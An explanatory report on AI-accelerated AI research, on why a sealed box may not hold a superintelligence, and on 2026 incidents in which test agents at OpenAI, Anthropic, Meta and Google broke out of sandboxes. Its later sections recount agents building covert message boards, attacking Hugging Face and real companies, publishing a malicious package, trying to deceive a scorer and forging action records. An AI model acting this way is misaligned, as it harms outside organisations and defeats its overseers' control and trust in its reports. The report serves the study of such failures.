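AI can do a sizeable share of the research without speeding it up much. By the weak-link arithmetic, if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if the AI-led share includes many jobs like the 800 fixes.

Converting lines of code into research output takes more assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025 and applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold figure. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption about quality looks doubtful because many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was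 still worse than human code in late 2025.

Surveys of how much AI helps people work give a wide range of answers. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median of 130 answers to a March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported working three times as fast at the median, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR (2026) also reviewed how Anthropic had used a staff survey in its February risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

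A randomised trial avoids the problem of self-assessment but has become hard to run. METR paid open-source developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks with AI and others without it. By February 2026, more of them were refusing to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% were holding back tasks they did not want to do unaided (METR, 2026). The trial therefore missed the people and tasks likely to gain most from AI, so its results would probably understate the benefit.

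Even a reliable productivity figure would not be enough to determine the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, measuring the pace directly is more informative.

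### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to do that between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment apart from free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the index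 might have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, though METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

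Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, when AI agents wrote very little of the companies' code. A new training method can evidently produce a speed-up of this size without automated research, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing faster progress to automation.

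Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still the best estimate available of how far AI has accelerated a leading company's progress, because METR saw data that no outside forecaster had.

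### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at a leading AI company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) and four had left one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how that would unfold, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

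Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which models become very good at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would follow, with researchers at the leading companies taking explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They also did not agree on dates.

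According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer in the more detailed breakdown, 10 expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on circumstances. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Participants who expected release cited companies' need for revenue and investment. Participants were split on regulatory "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

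These counts do not represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through research or workshops on self-improving AI, and asked early participants to suggest others. The interviews took place before most of the changes of 2026. Some participants said at the time that AI systems could handle software tasks of one or two hours, and within about half a year Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours.

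### How near the loop is to sustaining itself

Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the required level. They rely on the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each point on the capabilities index has to raise research productivity by about 15% to reach that level and has recently raised it by about 9%.

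That comparison depends on how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that it triples each year, but the estimates they list include 2.5-fold for the pretraining of large models and tenfold for all stages of training combined. With everything else in the calculation unchanged, a 2.5-fold rate raises the requirement to about 18% per point, while a tenfold rate lowers it to about 7%, which recent gains would already exceed. "Not yet" is therefore the most likely answer on their central assumptions, but a different growth rate could change it.

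METR's newer estimate makes a strong loop more plausible but doesn't show that the loop has passed this threshold. If a company's progress doubles in speed and then stays at the new pace, that is a large one-off gain, and Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

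*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of recent trends by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on a short series of Anthropic's own ratings and assumes the trend will continue through the tasks that have so far been hardest to automate. But forecasters have also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

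## Why a sealed environment might not hold a superintelligence

If a developer's automated researchers produced a system far more capable than expected, the developer would want to study it before trusting it. Containment seems to allow this. The system runs in a sealed environment where people watch what it does, and they give it access to the outside world only if they like what they see. Even a developer who had worked hard to make the system harmless would have good reason to check, because mistakes do much less damage inside the sealed environment than outside it.

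Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do. According to the summary of the book in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), capability control also includes making the system depend on rewards that people control, running it on inferior hardware or data, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Bostrom's other category, motivation selection, covers attempts to give the system goals that people approve of. Boxing is attractive because it appears to work whatever the system's goals are.

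In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to keep a program that handles someone's private data from passing the data to anyone else. He called this the confinement problem, and Chalmers recognised it as an ancestor of AI boxing. A superintelligence might be harder to confine than an ordinary dishonest program because it might think of ways to leak data that nobody else has, rather than relying on those its author thought of.

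### A prisoner with time to think

Vinge's case against confinement is that a superintelligence could think much faster than the people confining it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master takes a minute to reply, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next message, and an eight-hour shift lasts more than 900 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of subjective time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom.

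This prisoner has an ordinary human mind that runs fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", so his argument requires much less than a true superintelligence. It does assume that an ordinary mind could escape the prison, given enough time. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Similarly, if no human mind could find a way out of a particular box, extra centuries would not help.

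Thinking faster also doesn't give the prisoner more information. If the keepers send a hundred messages a day, the prisoner has about 27 years to think about each one, but it can learn about a particular keeper only from those messages. And a plan that depends on people following advice can move only as fast as they do, which gives other people time to notice. The years that Vinge thought sufficient are only a few minutes for the keepers, barely enough to read one long message. His argument is more convincing if the prisoner has weeks of the keepers' time, which would give it tens of thousands of years to prepare.

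The keepers own the computer, however, so they can choose how fast the system runs. Chalmers pointed out that people could slow a simulation's clock while they decided what to do about the systems inside. A mind slowed to human pace would lose the speed advantage Vinge described, along with much of its value to its owners. Vinge saw a similar drawback in the other kind of confinement he considered, building rules into the system's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the system clearly less capable than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. The same reasoning applies to slow systems and tightly sealed ones. Drexler's proposal to confine advanced machines and use their results could therefore fail even if the box worked perfectly, because people might not use it.

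### The leakproof world

Chalmers proposed a stricter kind of box at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. According to Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, Chalmers thought that letting AI systems evolve in a simulated world was both the most plausible and the safest path to superintelligence. He said developers should create AI only in simulations, allow no "red pills", provide no external input and go slowly. In the film *The Matrix*, people who swallow a red pill wake up outside the simulation they have been living in, so "no red pills" means that nothing the inhabitants do can open a way out.

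Chalmers would keep information out of the box as well as in, which is unusual for a container. He writes, "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". Systems that could see how their observers reacted might learn to manipulate them. The rule would also make the observations more trustworthy, because a system that had never heard of people would not know they were testing it, and so would have no reason to fake good behavior until they released it.

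Chalmers was less confident in an article he published the following year. He argued that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless because its makers could not observe it, since anything they observed would have some effect on them. Much of the benefit of superintelligence would also come from using it in the real world, so the makers would keep some way to give the systems more access, and people would decide when to do so.

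A superintelligence that could talk to its observers could describe the diseases it would cure and the people who would die in the coming days unless somebody let it help. Even without talking, it might behave in ways that made them want to release it, if it had read enough human writing to understand human psychology. Keeping information out would make this harder, but Chalmers concluded that some would always get in. A superintelligence might infer something about the people who designed its simulated world from quirks in the design. Even without such clues, it might plan for the possibility that it had designers.

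Chalmers therefore judged that people almost certainly cannot confine a superintelligence to a virtual world if it wants to get out. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier systems, at or somewhat above the human level. He thought it reasonable to expect that, at least initially, people could observe these systems without giving them control over the real world, and he considered this almost certainly safer than starting with robots. If the systems proved benign, their makers could relax the confinement in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the systems robot bodies and access to their own code.

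This advice depends on knowing when the early period has ended. A system that improves itself inside the box might become able to escape before anyone notices, which is a good reason for the rule about going slowly. The builders' confidence in the box would be a poor guide. In a comment under Wood's post, Martin Budden applied the security expert Bruce Schneier's maxim that anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break. Even if builders can't find a way out of their own simulation, a more intelligent system inside it might.

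### Isolation against ability

In a commentary on Chalmers's article, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that a mind cut off from the world could not become superintelligent, because intelligence needs a body that acts in a rich environment. He thought that values need such an environment too, and that without them an intelligence explosion would slow and level off. If Heylighen is right, a perfectly sealed environment would be safe because nothing very intelligent could develop inside it.

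Chalmers answered that developers can supply the body and the environment, in reality or in simulation. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI can never become superintelligent, but both options weaken the box. A robot body puts the system in the physical world before the developers want it there. A simulation rich enough to stand in for human society would have to contain a lot of information about that society, which breaks the rule against input. Developers could reveal less by inventing an alien society, but nobody knows whether a useful kind of intelligence would develop there. Budden worried that such an intelligence might be too alien to deal with, and that it would regard people as its jailers.

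Isolation also makes self-improvement harder. Chalmers considered a simulated world detailed enough to contain its inhabitants' brains, and found that it would take enormous computing power. Most virtual worlds today use a design that needs less computing, in which one program runs a simplified physics and other programs run the inhabitants' minds. The inhabitants could dissect their own bodies without ever finding a brain, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and matter are separate. They could not easily study or redesign their own minds unless the developers gave them special access. An intelligence explosion would therefore be hard to start, and Chalmers thought this might not be a bad thing, since people could study the early systems without worrying about an explosion.

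Limiting what a confined AI can output involves a similar trade-off. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's suggestion to let the AI answer only yes or no, which leaves less room for persuasion. Each answer then carries at most one bit of information. Twenty answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so chemists could use the system to choose the most promising drug from their own long list. But it could not explain its choice, and designing a new drug with it would take a very large number of questions.

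Developers train today's most capable models on enormous amounts of human writing, so they abandoned the rule against input from the start. Nobody has produced comparable general ability in a simulated world without human data. This fits Heylighen's view, although it may only show that text was the easiest place to begin. Either way, a superintelligence built with current methods would start with the knowledge about people that Chalmers most wanted to keep from it.

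### The AI-box games

Chalmers assumed that a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed environment. Yudkowsky had earlier tried to support that claim with role-plays. People kept telling him that developers could keep an AI on sealed hardware with a single text channel, and that nothing it typed could make them release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat while a doubter played the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end.

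The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including rejecting every argument without giving a reason. Neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except the result, unless both agree.

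Some of these rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper cannot consult friends or a committee. The AI player also makes up the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept, within the game, that the AI has provided one.

Yudkowsky won both early games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, when the stake was $20. He later played three more for larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. Tuxedage, a later player, reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that he won one game as the AI, then lost two against the players who had offered the most money for a game. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later gatekeeper admits releasing the AI.

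Winning three games out of five is remarkable when the other side can win by typing "no" for two hours. But five games are too few to show how often people would give in. Even if the opponents had been a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because Yudkowsky chose early opponents who supported boxing and could not imagine losing, while the later ones offered large stakes and seemed mostly curious. No one knows how many other games people have played without reporting the result.

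Even a small sample can show that a firm decision made in advance does not always protect a gatekeeper, if a person can talk even one confident gatekeeper into opening the box. But the transcripts are unpublished, so outsiders cannot see why the gatekeepers gave in, which weakens even this conclusion. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have agreed to announce a release because the story would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, which would not be a reason to release a dangerous machine.

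Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by saying that anyone who read the winning argument would insist it would not have worked on them. He has revealed only that he used no especially clever trick. The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested a partial remedy in which outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firmly the gatekeeper meant to refuse. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

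The game is both easier and harder for the gatekeeper than the real situation would be. A player who gives in loses a few dollars or some pride, while a real gatekeeper might cause a catastrophe and would presumably try harder. But a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for months or years against a system more persuasive than any person and able to offer real cures and money. The games also test only persuasion, so they provide no evidence about technical weaknesses. AI systems that left their test environments in 2026 showed that those weaknesses matter too.

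### No program can check every program

People who observe a confined AI eventually have to decide whether it is safe to release. Yampolskiy was so pessimistic about their chances of judging correctly that he thought they should never release it. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and he thought it would be better if the first one were benign. Alfonseca and colleagues turned the decision into a mathematical question, asking whether one program could examine any other program and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people.

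They proved that the answer is no, using a result about a simpler question. The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose someone had written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

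Alfonseca and colleagues then showed that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, called HaltHarm, that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

The proof assumes that T is cut off from the outside world, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops on I. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could therefore find out whether T stops on I by checking HaltHarm. Since a perfect halting checker is impossible, a perfect harm checker is too.

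This result applies to a superintelligent machine under two assumptions. The first is that the machine can run any program on any input, because its software and the world it responds to are both arbitrarily complex. The second is that it can take at least one harmful action. If both hold, no algorithm can block every harmful run of the machine while allowing every harmless one.

The core of the argument dates from 1953, as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). That year, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same difficulty affects every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which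 uses the same trick. The new program runs T on I and, if T stops, then behaves like a program that has the property.

The result is therefore not specific to harm. Similarly, no program can always determine whether two other programs behave identically. Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that no general test can determine whether a program is superintelligent, because superintelligence is also a non-trivial property. People may therefore not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, which bears on Chalmers's advice about early systems.

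### What the theorem leaves open

No method can work for every program, but a developer only needs one that works for a particular program. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, but the example also shows that people can settle particular cases of a problem that is undecidable in general. A busy beaver is a very simple computer that, among those with the same number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. The best known machine with five states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but when the paper appeared in 2021, nobody had proved that about 40 other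 five-state machines would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases by studying the machines a few at a time, and proved that the best known machine was the five-state busy beaver.

The theorem also depends on an unusually demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A locked room with no connections would fail this test because it also blocks harmless actions. So would a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker can exist, and it would never approve a harmful program if its standard of proof was sound and its definition of harm was right. But it would also reject many harmless programs, so like every other kind of isolation, it would trade usefulness for safety.

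Real computers, unlike Turing's idealised machines, have limited memory. A computer with a fixed memory can be in only so many different states, and if it returns to an earlier one without new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, a checker could watch for a repeated state to decide whether a program on such a machine ever stops. This is impractical because the number of possible states of a single gigabyte of memory has more than two billion digits. The practical obstacle is the system's size and complexity, which would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

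In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues claimed that containment was impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they claimed only that "total containment" was impossible, and added that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small but positive level. A small error rate is less reassuring if a superintelligence writes the programs that the checker examines than if errors happen at random, because the superintelligence could look for the rare cases in which the checker is wrong.

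The main remaining disagreement is whether a superintelligence has to be able to run arbitrary programs. CSER argues that engineers could build one that does not, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, and this does not make people unpredictable in principle. Engineers already use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and CSER mentions an operating system that researchers have verified this way. Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected in their paper that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the whole world.

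Current practice supports their side of this argument. Much of the value of today's AI agents comes from their ability to write and run new programs, which CSER would have engineers leave out. Developers could restrict this ability, but they would lose a lot of useful work. CSER also accepts that a complex program may be very hard to predict even when no theorem rules out predicting it, and regards this as a potentially great source of risk.

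Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest designing AI systems so that their safety can be proved. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as its makers intend. But if engineers start from a limited set of operations that they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, they can build an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee. The design should also ensure that every system stops after a finite number of steps. This approach would avoid the undecidability result, but it requires a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which nobody has for a system that acts in the real world. Developers of large neural networks currently train a network first and then try to find out what it will do.

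## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

When developers test how well a model can break into computers, they usually switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability, and rely on a sandbox to keep the attacks away from real targets. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during testing.

### The early signs at OpenAI

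The most serious known case grew out of a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, and on an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a shared service on OpenAI's network.

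Many of these systems had been given a task they could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

Agents had been misusing the shared service since the spring, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both activities around that time, but the people in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board.

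A security monitor raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board to move through the network, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

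### The attack on Hugging Face

By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, whom OpenAI invited to investigate. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material related to the test.

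On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had publicly exposed. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, and in less than 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and other private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took over a program that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal, and used someone's account at another service to store files.

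Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were now attacking the company's own research systems. The agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines there and, Axios reported, could read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Its agents had been on the internet for eleven days before the alert, and the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI learned that they were behind it.

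### Cheating, persistence and the imagined scorer

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and said they attacked to steal answers. The outside investigators found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. No honest attempt at an impossible task could pass that check. The agents therefore tried to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

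Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting their calculated flags on the first day, so the attack did not improve their scores.

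OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. There is good evidence that persistence mattered. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join in.

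OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had therefore partly taught the model to look for ways around obstacles, although it never intended to teach it to attack anyone.

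The message board made this tendency more dangerous. One agent assigned work to many others, and agents that had little computing budget left volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. Pressure from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

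The models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before they act, contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few agents refused to take part. But the investigators found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

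Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain such entries. All the forgeries that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer. But human investigators depend on the same records, and a more skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

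OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to this test. In later experiments, the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT made the models more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. The company also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for.

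### Limits on the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research took no payment for the investigation, but they used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. OpenAI first offered the three investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine of its researchers, which is unusually open for an AI company.

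OpenAI also restricted the inquiry to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry therefore did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company had responded properly. The investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them at most thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) also criticised OpenAI's own report for leaving out the exact instructions the agents had received.

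Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had deceived them, but they could not rule this out. They did catch it making errors and describing the attackers' behaviour too charitably. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

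The message counts and the main sequence of events are probably reliable, because several kinds of record support them. The investigators' account of motives depends more on the AI readers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since argued that such investigations need broader access, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

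### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

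The fictional target in one test shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, obtaining credentials and several hundred rows of data from a live database. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to obtain money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's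 infrastructure.

In a third test, an internal research model failed to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

These intrusions went unnoticed for much longer than the one at Hugging Face. The earliest of the first three happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after it began its review. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went undetected until August. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations affected by the first three intrusions, and neither had noticed anything.

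Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers want, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and often repeated this in its chain of thought. Anthropic revised that view in September after a fuller assessment of the first three incidents. It found biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

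Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

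Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as severe. The biased reasoning could still cause harm. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads chains of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation also misled the monitor. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with wider access than it had at OpenAI.

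### The UK institute's report and the cases at Meta and Google

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in Anthropic's own incidents, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The model misused this access and did not have to escape a sealed environment, so the case is more about unauthorised actions than containment.

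Meta said in August that one of its models had also hacked a real system during pre-release testing. Google confirmed a similar case in September, which The Indian Express reported under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four leading developers had now acknowledged intrusions within about two months. Anthropic found its cases only by looking for them, so the cluster may be due as much to companies searching their records as to a sudden change in the models.

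### Escape as a means to an end

OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, then got past it again after engineers repaired it. Anthropic's models went through an opening that people had left by mistake, and the UK institute had deliberately opened a way out. The OpenAI case is therefore by far the strongest evidence that current models can break out of a sandbox when its developer is trying to keep them in.

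Testers at OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the models to break into something, but had not asked them to leave the test environment. The exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which was told to attempt an escape in a test that Anthropic described in April. Such a test can measure a model's ability to escape, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do unasked.

None of the investigations found a system trying to gain lasting freedom. Anthropic reported in July that Claude had neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. At OpenAI, investigators sorted the agents' reasons for joining the attack into seven groups, and none was a wish to keep running. Some agents did nearly the opposite. One told another to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning that the second agent would almost certainly fail its own task, and the second agent agreed.

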